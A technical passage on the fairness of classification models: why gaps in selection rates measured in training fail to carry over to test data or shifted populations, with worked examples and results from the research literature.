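On Adult, the limit was a version of the 80% rule, which required each of four overlapping groups to have a selection rate of at least 80% of the overall rate. The constrained networks met it in training, but on test data the worst group fell short by an average of 1.1 percentage points. Using separate data roughly halved the shortfall but raised the error rate, because it left only half of the records for fitting the model.

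The COMPAS limit applied to true positive rates, and the results look more like memorisation. Even without a constraint, the network exceeded the limit by only 0.004 in training but by 0.046 on test data, and its error rate rose from 0.216 to 0.353. A network that has memorised many of the training outcomes makes few mistakes about either group in the training data, so a constraint on the same records has little to correct. Applying the constraint to separate data removed most of the violation. This did not help on a third dataset, where the task was to match business listings and the worst test violation was 0.073 with shared data and 0.072 with separate data.

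Cotter and colleagues also proved that, for idealised versions of their method, the difference between the violations on the second half and in the population depends on the size of that half and the number of limits, not on the complexity of the model. This matters most for large networks, although the evidence that they overfit fairness constraints is mixed. *Equal Improvability* (2022) cites a 2021 study by Cherepanova and colleagues in which large deep learning models overfitted these constraints and made unfair predictions on test data. The 2022 paper reports no such problem in its own over-parameterised models, but it used a different measure of fairness, based on rejected people's chances of improving enough to be accepted.

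### Constraints on a stand-in

Many training methods limit a smooth substitute for the RD instead of the RD itself. They improve a model in small steps by following the slope of a loss function, and a decision that jumps from refusal to approval has no useful slope. Developers therefore replace the decision with a smooth function of the person's distance from the decision boundary, where the distance is positive for approvals and negative for refusals. *Fairness Constraints* (2015) introduced a widely used version, which limits the covariance between group membership and this distance.

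Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, showed what the covariance constraint controls. With the groups coded as +1 and −1,

covariance = 2 × (share in A) × (share in B) × (mean distance in A − mean distance in B).

A covariance of zero therefore means that the groups have the same average distance, but their selection rates can still be very different. Suppose each group has ten people. In group A, five have a distance of +1 and five have −1. In group B, one has +9 and nine have −1. Both averages are zero, but the classifier approves five people in group A and one in group B, so the RD is 0.40.

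The next table shows other stand-ins applied to the same 20 people. The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), that rises from 0 to 1.

| Stand-in for the decision | Average in A | Average in B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sigmoid of the distance | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Sigmoid of five times the distance | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Actual decision | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

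The person at +9 makes the training gap too small, because one very confident approval offsets nine refusals in the average. The sigmoid never exceeds 1, so it limits that person's influence. A steeper sigmoid comes closer to the real decision, but a very steep one is almost flat away from the boundary, which leaves little gradient for training to use.

Such people are common enough to matter. When Yao and colleagues trained linear classifiers on three datasets, 7.6% of the test records in Adult, 5.1% in COMPAS and 0.8% in a set of bank marketing records were unusually far from the boundary. The classifiers approved almost all of these people. In their experiments, a sigmoid with adjustable steepness gave smaller test gaps than stand-ins without an upper limit.

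Unlike overfitting, this failure is already visible in the training data. Counting approvals in the example gives the RD of 0.40, and collecting more records would not remove it. A developer can miss it by reporting that the model satisfied its "fairness constraint" without calculating the RD. A stand-in that closely matches the sample gap is not enough either. When Yao and colleagues adjusted the stand-ins during training to follow the sample gap more closely, this helped the stand-ins without an upper limit but sometimes made the test gap slightly worse for the sigmoids. They suggest that the remaining difference between the sample gap and the population gap may explain the worse results.

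### Choosing the model with the smallest gap

Developers usually train many models, with different settings, random seeds or stopping points, and choose one using a validation set, a sample held out to compare them. If the gap influences the choice, the validation set has been used for tuning, and the gap measured on it is a training gap.

Suppose every candidate has a true RD of 0.10, measured on the validation set with a standard error of 0.058. If the measurement errors are independent, the smallest measured absolute gap falls quickly as the number of candidates grows.

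| Models compared | Median of the smallest measured gap | True RD of the chosen model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.037 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.011 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.10 |

The chance that at least one model shows a gap below 0.05 is about 98% with 20 models, compared with 19% with one. The search has the same effect as tuning, even though the developer did not train any model to reduce its gap on these people.

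This example is pessimistic because it assumes independence. Real candidates often agree about most applicants, so their measured gaps rise and fall together, and comparing 100 slight variants may leave no more room for luck than comparing a handful of unrelated models. Candidates can also differ in their true gaps, in which case the one with the smallest measured gap will probably have a smaller true gap than average, though a larger one than was measured. A third sample, used only once, will show how much larger.

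### How large is the effect in experiments?

Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, gave the problem a formal definition. For a sample with n0 and n1 people in the two groups, they define the gap as

| (sum of outputs in group 0)/(n0 + 2) − (sum of outputs in group 1)/(n1 + 2) |.

The added 2s prevent division by zero when a group is missing and make little difference in large samples. Each model output lies between 0 and 1. If the outputs are decisions, the gap is almost exactly the absolute RD, and if they are scores, it is the difference in average score. The fairness generalization error is the expected gap on a fresh sample minus the gap on the training sample, averaged over training samples and the models they produce.

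Under this definition, the "population" gap is an expected sample gap, so it includes the upward bias from taking absolute values. This bias cancels out for a classifier fixed in advance, because it appears in both terms, but not for a classifier tuned to a training gap of zero. In the threshold example above, the definition gives an error of about 0.065, although the true gap averages 0.046.

Laakom and colleagues trained neural networks on COMPAS with gender as the group attribute. They compared plain training with three regularizers, which are penalties added to the loss. DiffDP penalises a smooth version of the gap, HSIC penalises a general measure of dependence between outputs and groups, and the third is the prejudice remover of Kamishima and colleagues. For each training size, they drew 21 sets of records and split each set 50 times into a training half and a test half, for a total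 of 1,050 runs.

All four methods had a noticeable generalization error, especially with little data. Compared with plain training, some regularizers reduced this error slightly and others increased it, in some cases doubling it. A regularizer that increases the error can still make decisions more equal on test data. Suppose plain training gives a gap of 0.14 on training data and 0.16 on test data, while a regularizer gives 0.01 and 0.05. The generalization error doubles from 0.02 to 0.04, but the test gap is less than a third as large.

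The regularizers' test gaps changed in different ways as the data grew. "Balanced" means each small batch of training records contained equal numbers of men and women.

| Average test gap, COMPAS by gender | 250 training records | 1,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDP | 0.056 | 0.035 | 0.026 |
| DiffDP, balanced | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| HSIC | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.098 |
| HSIC, balanced | 0.059 | 0.022 | 0.008 |
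| Prejudice remover | 0.128 | 0.138 | 0.136 |
| Prejudice remover, balanced | 0.106 | 0.125 | 0.126 |

With DiffDP, the gap fell by more than half between 250 and 2,500 records, as expected if sampling error caused much of it. Part of the fall comes from less noisy measurement, because the test half grew along with the training half. The gaps for the unbalanced HSIC and the prejudice remover hardly changed with more data, which suggests that the penalty was too weak or applied to the wrong quantity. On Adult, with 7,500 to 20,000 training records, the gap between men and women under DiffDP also stayed almost constant, at 0.037 to 0.039.

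Laakom and colleagues describe the benefit of balancing as an order-of-magnitude reduction. That is roughly true of DiffDP and HSIC at the largest size, but the prejudice remover improved by only about 7%. Balancing may also work by strengthening the penalty. In the covariance formula above, the multiplier 2 × (share in A) × (share in B) is 0.50 for equal groups and 0.32 for an 80:20 split, so the same difference between groups produces a larger penalty in a balanced batch.

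In a test half of 2,500 people, a classifier that approved about half of them would have an average absolute gap of more than 0.01 by chance, even if its true RD were zero. The gap of 0.003 was therefore probably computed from scores that varied little from person to person, or from decisions that were the same for almost everyone. In either case, the gap would not show that a useful classifier had reached an RD of 0.003.

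### When does a training gap carry over?

The main theorem of Laakom and colleagues limits the generalization error using mutual information, which measures how much the trained model reveals about the training records. It is zero if the model ignores them and large if the model memorises them. In its simplest form, with fixed group sizes and n records in total,

error ≤ ( 1/(n0 + 2) + 1/(n1 + 2) ) × √( n × I / 2 ),

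where I is the mutual information between the model and the features and groups of the people in the sample.

The first factor is smallest when the groups are equal in size. With 1,000 records, it is 0.0040 for groups of 500 and 500, and 0.0109 for groups of 900 and 100. At the same I, the limit is 2.7 times as high for the unequal groups. The standard error of the RD would be only 1.7 times as high if the selection rates stayed the same, so the theorem probably overstates the effect of imbalance.

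The formula does not include true outcomes, because the RD depends only on decisions and groups. A developer can therefore check the test gap on new applicants without waiting to see who repays. The corresponding limit for equalized odds does involve outcomes and depends on the size of the smallest combination of group and outcome. In the lender's table at the start, that combination is the 40 people in group B who would repay.

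Another theorem covers the true population gap, without the bias of an expected sample gap. Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, proved that if the mutual information is at most κ, and the groups make up shares p0 and p1 of the population, then

average |population gap − training gap| ≤ (1/p0 + 1/p1) × √( (κ + ln 2) / (2n) ).

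In large samples, the training gap is therefore close to the gap on new data from the same population if κ grows more slowly than the number of records and neither group's share shrinks towards zero. Limiting what the model reveals about group membership is not enough, because the model could still memorise the other features. The formula uses the true group shares to calculate the training gap, so estimating them from the sample adds further error.

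The limit guarantees a small difference only when there are many records. Suppose κ is 10 nats (about 14 bits), which is very little for a neural network. Guaranteeing an average difference of at most 0.05 would take about 34,000 records with groups of equal size, and about 264,000 if one group made up a tenth of the population. The actual difference may be much smaller than the limit, so having fewer records than this does not show that the model has overfitted.

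Zamani and colleagues extend the result to a developer who examines the same data repeatedly and then chooses among saved versions of a model. Each step has its own limit on how much new information it may reveal, and κ becomes the sum of these limits, including those for versions the developer discarded.

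## Which changes in the population move the gap, and which leave it alone?

Suppose now that the classifier is fixed and only the population changes, the reverse of the setup so far. The rates below are for whole populations, so they have no sampling error.

A fixed classifier makes the same decision about any two people with the same recorded features and group. Let h(x, A) be 1 if it approves members of group A with features x, and 0 if it refuses them. Then

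selection rate of A = Σ P(x | A) × h(x, A),

where the sum runs over all combinations of features. Neither the relative sizes of the groups nor the chance of each outcome appears in this formula. The RD of a fixed classifier therefore depends only on how features are distributed within each group, and a pure group-share shift or a pure concept shift leaves it unchanged.

The lender from the first section approved 50 of 100 applicants in group A and 30 of 100 in group B. Suppose group B now sends 300 applicants of the same kind as before. The lender still approves 50% and 30%, so the RD is still 0.20, but overall accuracy falls from 84% to 81% because the lender makes more mistakes on group B, which now makes up more of the applicants. Suppose instead that a recession causes 9 of the 45 good borrowers approved in group A to default, with no change in their recorded features. The lender approves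 the same 50 people, so the RD is again 0.20, but accuracy in group A falls from 90% to 81%.

According to *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2021), a limit on the RD in the source data also holds in the target data if the features the classifier uses have the same distribution within each group in both. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if incomes rise only among people the classifier would have approved anyway, the features change but the RD does not.

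The approval threshold must also stay fixed, which it does not when an institution has a quota. Suppose a lender funds the best 40% of applications. In group A, 60% of applicants are strong and 40% average. In group B, 20% are strong, 20% average and 60% weak. With groups of equal size, the strong applicants fill the quota exactly and the RD is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. If group B grows to 80% of the applicants, only 28% of all applicants are strong, so the lender also funds half of the average ones. The selection rates become 0.80 and 0.30 and the RD rises to 0.50, although nothing has changed within either group.

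A change in the shares of some other attribute can move the RD even when the threshold is fixed. Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift*, allow for this by separating the attribute whose shares change from the one that defines the gap. An auditor might compare men with women while the ethnic make-up of the population changes. Suppose a classifier selects 50% of men in both the ethnic majority and the minority, 50% of majority women, and 30% of minority women. If the minority makes up 10% of each sex, the RD between men and women is 0.02. If it makes up 50%, the RD is 0.10. The selection rate for each combination of sex and ethnicity stays the same, but the mix of features among women changes.

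### Four shifts and four measures

The other measures, including the predictive value gap, depend on different parts of the population. The predictive value gap is the difference between groups in positive predictive value, which is the share of selected people whose true outcome is positive. On the lender's original table, the gap is 45/50 − 24/30 = 0.10.

| | Risk difference | Equalized odds gap | Predictive value gap | Overall accuracy |
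|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-share shift | Same: each group has the same features as before | Same: each error rate describes a single group | Same: each predictive value describes a single group | Can change: the larger group counts for more in the average |
| Covariate shift | Can change: more or fewer people have features that lead to approval | Can change: people with the same outcome have a different mix of features | Can change: the approved people have a different mix of features | Can change: hard cases become more or less common |
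| Label shift within groups | Can change: the classifier approves true positives and true negatives at different rates | Same: people with a given outcome and group have the same features | Can change: true positives make up a different share of those approved | Can change: the classifier may be right more often about one outcome than the other |
| Concept shift | Same: neither the features nor the decisions change | Can change: some people move from one outcome to the other | Can change: the same approved people have different outcomes | Can change: decisions that were right may now be wrong |

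A shift that can change the gap does not always do so. Under label shift, for instance, a group's accuracy stays the same if the classifier is right equally often on the group's positive and negative examples.

Comparing the accuracy column with other papers requires care. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) describes classification error as invariant when the outcome has the same distribution given the features, as it does under covariate shift. The paper's formula is for the error among people with given features. The average error over everybody can still change because the mix of features changes.

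Real shifts often combine several rows of the table. Schrouff and colleagues give the example of a new medical device, which may produce different images and also bring in different patients. When they compared skin patients in the United States and Colombia, their tests detected changes in the patients' ages, in how common some conditions were among patients of the same age and sex, and in the images of patients with the same condition. None of the conditions for an unchanged gap held. Even when several things change at once, they affect the RD only through the features within each group. The equalized odds gap also depends on the outcomes, which may not be known for months or years.

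### When the mix of people changes

Suppose a classifier selects 60% of people with a high level of education and 10% of the rest, whether they are men or women. In the source, half of each sex is highly educated, so both selection rates are 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35 and the RD is zero. In the target, the highly educated share of women is only 0.3. Their selection rate falls to

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25,

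and the RD between men and women becomes 0.10. If the men's share had also fallen to 0.3, the RD would have stayed at zero. What matters here is how differently the two groups change, not how much the population changes overall.

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for splitting such a difference into parts. It divides people into strata, such as levels of education, and writes a group's selection rate as the sum of each stratum's share times its selection rate. The change in the group's rate is then

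Σ (change in share × average rate) + Σ (average share × change in rate),

where each average is the midpoint of the source and target values. The first sum is the composition part and the second is the within-stratum part. Applying the formula to each group and subtracting gives the same split for the change in RD. In the example, the composition part for women is −0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = −0.10, which accounts for the whole change.

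With a fixed classifier this has to be so if the strata include every feature it uses, because people in the same stratum then always get the same decision. A within-stratum part means that the strata are too coarse or that somebody has altered the classifier. Suppose the classifier also uses income, and highly educated women in the target earn less than those in the source. Their selection rate falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the women's overall rate falls to 0.22, and the RD becomes 0.13. The size of each part now depends on which rates and shares the analyst uses:

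| Rates used for composition | Shares used for the within-stratum part | Composition | Within-stratum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Target | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Target | Source | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Average | Average | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Some analysts use source values for both parts and report the remainder separately as an interaction term. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a study of how exposed jobs are to AI, includes such a term. In the example, the two parts are 0.10 and 0.05, and the interaction is −0.02. The interaction is negative because the stratum where women's selection rate fell also shrank.

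Economists use a related method, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published in 1973. It fits a separate regression for each group to explain a gap between two groups at one time, such as a wage gap. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) describes the two parts of the gap as an explained portion, due to differences in the groups' characteristics, and an unexplained portion, which reflects differences in how those characteristics relate to the outcome. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, conclude that this method and Kitagawa's share an aim but coincide only in special circumstances. According to the study of labour demand, the explained portion comes close to Kitagawa's composition part when the regression has an indicator for every stratum.

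The regression version also requires a reference. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) lists the usual choices, including the coefficients of one group, those of the other, and their average. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) examines how this choice can reverse the conclusion. Suppose 70% of group A and 30% of group B own their homes. A classifier selects 50% of owners and 30% of non-owners in group A, but 30% of owners and 40% of non-owners in group B. The selection rates are 0.44 and 0.37, so the RD is 0.07. At group A's rates, the difference in ownership contributes 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.08, slightly more than the whole gap. At group B's rates, it contributes 0.4 × (0.3 − 0.4) = −0.04, so the gap would have been wider without it. An analyst who reports only one figure could claim either that home ownership explains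 the gap or that it conceals part of it, depending on the reference.

### When base rates change

Under label shift within groups, the true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) stay the same and the base rate moves. The relation from the first section then gives the new selection rate:

selection rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR.

Take a classifier that starts with an RD of zero:

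| | Base rate | TPR | FPR | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50 |
| Group B, source | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.276 + 0.224 = 0.50 |
| Group B, target | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.46 + 0.16 = 0.62 |

When group B's base rate rises to 0.50, the absolute RD goes from zero to 0.12 in favour of group B, even though the two groups' base rates are now equal. The classifier had zero RD in the source only because it was more lenient towards group B, which offset that group's lower base rate. Once the base rates are equal, the same leniency produces a gap.

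The other measures tell a different story about the same change:

| A minus B | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 0 | −0.12 |
| True positive rate | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| False positive rate | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Accuracy | 0.05 | 0 |

An auditor who looked only at accuracy or predictive values would think the classifier had become fairer, and one who looked at equalized odds would see no change. Asiaee and Aryan found the same contrast in simulated data with this kind of shift. The equalized odds gap stayed at about 0.03 whatever the base rates, while the RD ranged from almost zero to more than 0.2.

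Base rates can change with or without moving the RD. Suppose group B's repayment rate rises from 0.30 to 0.50. If this happens because more applicants have the steady incomes typical of people who repay, it is a label shift, and the RD moves by 0.12. If it happens because a government scheme helps existing borrowers keep up their payments, with no change in their recorded features at application, it is a concept shift, and the RD stays the same. An analyst has to look at the features to tell the two shifts apart.

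### Why parity rarely survives a change in base rates

The selection rate can also be written as FPR + base rate × s, where the slope s = TPR − FPR is the change in the selection rate for each unit of change in the base rate. Classifiers that separate the two outcomes well have steep slopes, and a perfect classifier has a slope of 1. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes a trade-off between a classifier's accuracy and how reliably its parity carries over under label shift.

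Asiaee and Aryan proved that a classifier generally cannot have equal selection rates under two different sets of base rates. The proof takes only a few lines. Let bA and bB be the base rates in the source, and bA′ and bB′ those in the target. Parity in both populations means that

FPR_A + bA × sA = FPR_B + bB × sB

FPR_A + bA′ × sA = FPR_B + bB′ × sB.

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the false positive rates and leaves

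(bA′ − bA) × sA = (bB′ − bB) × sB.

If parity holds in the source, it holds in the target exactly when this equation is true. The theorem gives two cases where it is. In the first, the classifier has a slope of zero in both groups, which makes it no better than a coin toss. In the second, the two groups' base rates change in inverse proportion to their slopes. In the example above both slopes are 0.6, so both base rates must change by the same number of percentage points. If they rise from 0.50 to 0.60 and from 0.30 to 0.40, both selection rates become 0.56.

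The theorem's list is incomplete because the published proof omits a case that the equation allows. If only group A has a slope of zero, its base rate can change by any amount without disturbing parity, as long as group B's stays the same. This would happen if a lender decided group A's applications by coin toss but assessed group B's properly. The exception has little practical use.

A remark in the same paper goes wrong in a way that matters more. Asiaee and Aryan write that parity also survives if both base rates change in the same proportion. This does not follow from the theorem, and the example contradicts it. Suppose a recession halves both base rates, to 0.25 and 0.15. The selection rates become

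0.20 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.35 and 0.32 + 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.41,

so the RD is −0.06. For a proportional change to be harmless, bA × sA must equal bB × sB. Since the selection rates are equal in the source, that is true only if the two groups also have the same false positive rate. A bank that saw defaults double in both groups could not assume that its RD was safe.

The theorem is about exact parity, which few institutions require. With slopes of 0.6, one group's base rate could move by about eight percentage points before the absolute RD of the classifier in the example exceeded a limit of 0.05. The RD changes by (bA′ − bA) × sA − (bB′ − bB) × sB from any starting point, so a shift in base rates can narrow an existing gap as well as widen it.

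Changes in base rates can disturb equal predictive values too. Asiaee and Aryan show that predictive values stay equal only if the base rates satisfy a nonlinear constraint. The constraint is simpler in terms of odds, the base rate divided by one minus the base rate. The odds that a selected person is a true positive equal the group's base-rate odds times TPR/FPR. Equal predictive values therefore stay equal if both groups' base-rate odds change by the same factor. Parity requires a different pattern of changes, so a shift that preserves one property will usually disturb the other.

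### One gap for several sites

When a classifier is used at several sites, the gap for all the sites together can be very different from the gap at each one. Suppose two branches of a bank have the same number of applicants, half of them men and half women. One branch approves 50% of the men and 30% of the women, and the other approves 30% of the men and 50% of the women. The bank as a whole approves 40% of each sex, so its pooled RD is zero, even though each branch has a gap of 20 percentage points.

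Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, give an extreme version, in which one site approves only men and the other only women. (In federated learning, several organisations train a model together without sharing their records.) They measure disparity by how much information a decision gives about the applicant's sex, and divide it into three kinds:

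- Unique disparity appears both at the sites and in the pooled data, as when every site favours men.
- Redundant disparity appears only in the pooled data. If one site with 90% men approves everyone and another with 90% women refuses everyone, neither site has a gap, but the pooled RD is 0.80.
- Masked disparity appears only at the sites, as in the bank with two branches.

Masked disparity is a risk when the population shifts, because the branches' gaps cancel only when each branch handles a particular share of applications. If the first branch comes to handle 80% of applications from each sex, the bank approves 46% of men and 34% of women. The pooled RD rises from zero to 0.12, although neither branch has changed its decisions or its kind of customer. As with ethnicity earlier, the shift is in the shares of another attribute, here the branch.

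Wang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning*, proved that, in general, the pooled gap can be any size when every site gap is zero, and the site gaps can be any size when the pooled gap is zero. The site RDs alone are therefore not enough to calculate the pooled RD. Without sharing individual records, each site can report how many people it had in each group and how many of them it approved, and adding up these counts gives the pooled selection rates.

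The site RDs and the pooled RD are more closely related when the sites have a similar mix of groups. If every site has the same ratio of women to men, the pooled RD is a weighted average of the signed site RDs, so it cannot be larger than the largest of them. Wang and colleagues extend this to unequal mixes. If no site has an absolute RD above α, the pooled one is at most α + β, where β is the largest relative difference between a site's ratio of women to men and the pooled ratio. This bound is useful only if the sites have nearly the same ratio. Their example resembles the university in the first section. Neither department has a gap, but one has 90 female and 10 male applicants and the other has 10 female and 90 male, so the college as a whole has an absolute RD of 0.48. Here α is 0 and β is 8, so the bound is 8, which is uninformative because an absolute RD can never exceed 1.

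### When the classifier causes the shift

Institutions usually introduce a classifier to change what happens to people, so the classifier can alter the population on which they later evaluate it. Researchers call predictions that have this effect performative.

Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, analyse a case in which the applicants stay the same and only the decisions change. In their example, loan officers receive a prediction of whether an applicant will become a homeowner. High-income applicants make up 80% of group A and 60% of group B. Without a loan, 80% of high-income and 30% of low-income applicants become homeowners, and a loan multiplies the odds by 10. One classifier uses only a variable unrelated to income, loans or home ownership. It makes positive predictions for about 31% of applicants in each group, whether or not they become homeowners,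 so it starts with no RD and no equalized odds gap.

Now suppose the officers start to approve every applicant in group B with a positive prediction and otherwise carry on as before. The loans help more of these people to buy homes, so the predictions partly come true because the officers acted on them:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictions, A and B | 0.31 and 0.31 | 0.31 and 0.31 |
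| Loans, A and B | 0.70 and 0.60 | 0.70 and 0.72 |
| True positive rate, A and B | 0.31 and 0.31 | 0.31 and 0.35 |
| False positive rate, A and B | 0.31 and 0.31 | 0.31 and 0.14 |

This is a concept shift, since the chance of becoming a homeowner has changed for people with the same features. As the general result implies, the RD of the classifier stays at zero while an equalized odds gap opens. But the gap in loans has gone from 0.10 to −0.02. When people make the final decisions that affect applicants, the gap in those decisions can change even if the RD of the predictions does not.

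Mishler and Dalmasso recommend defining the error rates by what would have happened without the intervention, in this case whether the person would have become a homeowner without a loan. That outcome does not depend on what the officers do, so the resulting gaps stay the same. But nobody can observe it for people who got a loan, so an analyst has to estimate it under assumptions that they cannot fully test with the data.

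Applicants can also respond to a classifier by changing their features. In one of Chen and colleagues' models, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and people less than a distance m below the threshold try to raise theirs, where m represents how much effort they can make. Their chance of success falls steadily from 1 at the threshold to 0 at distance m, so on average half of them succeed and the selection rate rises by m/2. With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, both groups start with a selection rate of 0.50. If m is 0.2 in group A and 0.1 in group B, perhaps because group A can better afford courses or advice, the rates rise to 0.60 and 0.55, and the RD goes from 0 to 0.05.

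Chen and colleagues assume that these people actually become more qualified, which makes the change a covariate shift. If the applicants had only made their applications look better, the chance of repayment at a given score would change as well. Accuracy would fall, but the RD would still be 0.05, because it depends only on the features the classifier receives.

In another of their models, taken from earlier work by Raab and Liu, people decide whether to become qualified. The share of qualified people in the next period equals their share of the group's total pay-off in this one. Suppose qualified people in group A gain twice as much on average as unqualified people. A base rate of 0.50 then rises to 1.0/(1.0 + 0.5) = 0.67, and with a slope of 0.6 the group's selection rate rises by 0.10. If pay-offs depend only on approval, a classifier that is no better than a coin toss for group B gives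 people there no reward for becoming qualified. Group B's base rate and selection rate therefore stay the same, so an RD that started at zero becomes 0.10.

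## What happened when classifiers were trained on deliberately biased samples?

Limiting the gap between groups' selection rates while training a classifier equalises those rates in the training sample, but if the sample is unrepresentative, the rates in the population may still differ. Researchers can test this by over-representing some kinds of people in a training sample from a large dataset, then measuring the gap on records sampled without that bias.

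In an early experiment, Du and Wu trained logistic regression classifiers on biased samples of the Adult data and a set of Dutch census records. The classifiers predicted who had a high income, and the groups were men and women. From the first 35,000 of the 45,222 Adult records, Du and Wu kept 70% of people with ten or more years of education and 30% of the rest. This left 18,157 training records and raised the better-educated share from 55% to about 74%. From the first 45,000 Dutch records, they kept 75% of married people and 25% of unmarried people, which raised the married share from about 43% to 69%. The test sets were the remaining 10,222 Adult and 15,420 Dutch records. Because the selection depended only on a recorded feature, the change from training to test data is a covariate shift.

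They averaged the results over 20 runs and counted a classifier as fair if its absolute RD was at most 0.05.

| | Adult, training RD | Adult, test RD | Dutch, training RD | Dutch, test RD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, random training sample | 0.1562 | 0.1373 | 0.1498 | 0.1395 |
| No limit, biased training sample | 0.1344 | 0.1228 | 0.0378 | 0.1012 |
| Limit on the gap, biased training sample | 0.0231 | 0.0956 | 0.0289 | 0.0991 |

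The constrained classifier easily met the limit on both training samples, but its test gap was about four times its training gap on Adult and more than three times on the Dutch data. Sampling error in the test set cannot explain this. With about a third of the Adult records belonging to women, the test RD has a standard error of roughly 0.007, about a tenth of the 0.07 increase from training to test.

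On the Dutch data, even the unconstrained classifier had a training gap below 0.05, so a developer who checked only the training sample would have concluded that the model needed no correction. Adding a limit reduced the test gap only from 0.1012 to 0.0991, while accuracy fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The limit did somewhat better on Adult, reducing the test gap by 0.027 while lowering accuracy by 2.6 percentage points.

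The unconstrained gap on Adult shrank instead, from 0.1344 in training to 0.1228 on test data. Gaps can shrink under a shift, but this example is weak evidence of it, because with a random training sample and no shift the gap shrank even more, from 0.1562 to 0.1373. Differences of one or two hundredths in this experiment therefore provide little evidence about the effect of the biased selection.

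### Weighting the mistakes and weighting the limit

The usual remedy for a biased sample is to give each record an importance weight. If a person with given features had probability s of entering the sample, and the overall probability was S, the weight is S/s. Under-represented people then count for more. Du and Wu apply these weights to both the classifier's mistakes and the limit on the gap, and an invented example shows why the limit needs them too.

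Suppose a population has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and half of each sex has more education. A researcher keeps 70% of the people with more education and 30% of those with less.

| More education / less education | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 500 / 500 | 500 / 500 |
| Sample | 350 / 150 | 350 / 150 |
| Approved in the sample | 140 / 45 | 182 / 3 |
| Selection rate in the sample | 0.37 | 0.37 |
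| Selection rate in the population | 0.35 | 0.27 |

The RD is zero in the sample but 0.08 in the population. The classifier offsets its low approval rate for less educated women by approving more women with more education, and this balances only in the sample's mix of people. The correct weights are 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 for people with more education and 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 for the rest. With these weights, the selection rates in the sample are 0.35 and 0.27, so a limit of 0.05 on the weighted RD would rule this classifier out.

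Weighting only the mistakes gives errors about less educated people more influence on training, but an unweighted limit still compares 0.37 with 0.37. Du and Wu found the same pattern when they estimated the weights from unlabelled test records (features and groups without outcomes). On Adult, weighting only the mistakes gave a test gap of 0.1048, slightly worse than ordinary constrained training, and weighting the limit as well reduced it to 0.0416. On the Dutch data, weighting the limit as well reduced the gap from 0.0809 to 0.0405. Accuracy fell slightly on Adult, from 78.8% to 78.2%, and rose slightly on the Dutch data.

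In practice nobody knows the selection probabilities exactly. When unlabelled test records are available, Du and Wu estimate these probabilities by counting how often each combination of features occurs in the training sample and in the unlabelled data. Training then alternates between finding the weights that maximize the classifier's loss, within a margin around the estimates, and adjusting the classifier to reduce that loss.

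The margin comes from a theorem, and it is useful only when every combination of features is common. With 18,157 distinct combinations and a confidence level of 90%, the formula gives

margin = √(12.8 / expected number of matches for the rarest combination).

If the rarest combination has one expected match, the margin is 3.6, which is meaningless for a probability because probabilities range only from 0 to 1. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would require 1,280 matches.

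A version that needs no test records sorts the training data into 300 clusters, assumes that everyone in a cluster had the same chance of selection, and lets the clusters' weights differ from 1 by up to a set limit. Its test gaps were even smaller, at 0.0238 on Adult and 0.0373 on the Dutch data.

Du and Wu describe both versions as guaranteeing fairness in the worst case, but their formulas do not support this. The method searches for the weights that maximise the prediction loss while the classifier still meets the limit, not for the weights that would produce the widest gap. The limit also applies to the covariance between group and distance from the decision boundary, which, as shown earlier, can be zero while the RD is large. The evidence for the method is therefore the gaps measured on test data.

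Du and Wu report averages over 20 runs without their spread, and averaging does not remove the sampling error of a fixed test set. On Adult, that error alone is about ±0.014, so the measured gap of 0.0416 is compatible with a true gap anywhere from 0.028 to 0.056. The true gap is clearly smaller than 0.0956, but it could be above or below the limit of 0.05.

### The same method with and without a shift

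The difference between a classifier's training and test gaps reflects both the distribution shift and how the classifier fit its training sample. The effect of the shift is easier to see when the same kind of classifier is trained once on a random split and once on a biased one, and only the test gaps are compared. *Fairness-aware Agnostic Federated Learning* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2020) reports test gaps for both splits.

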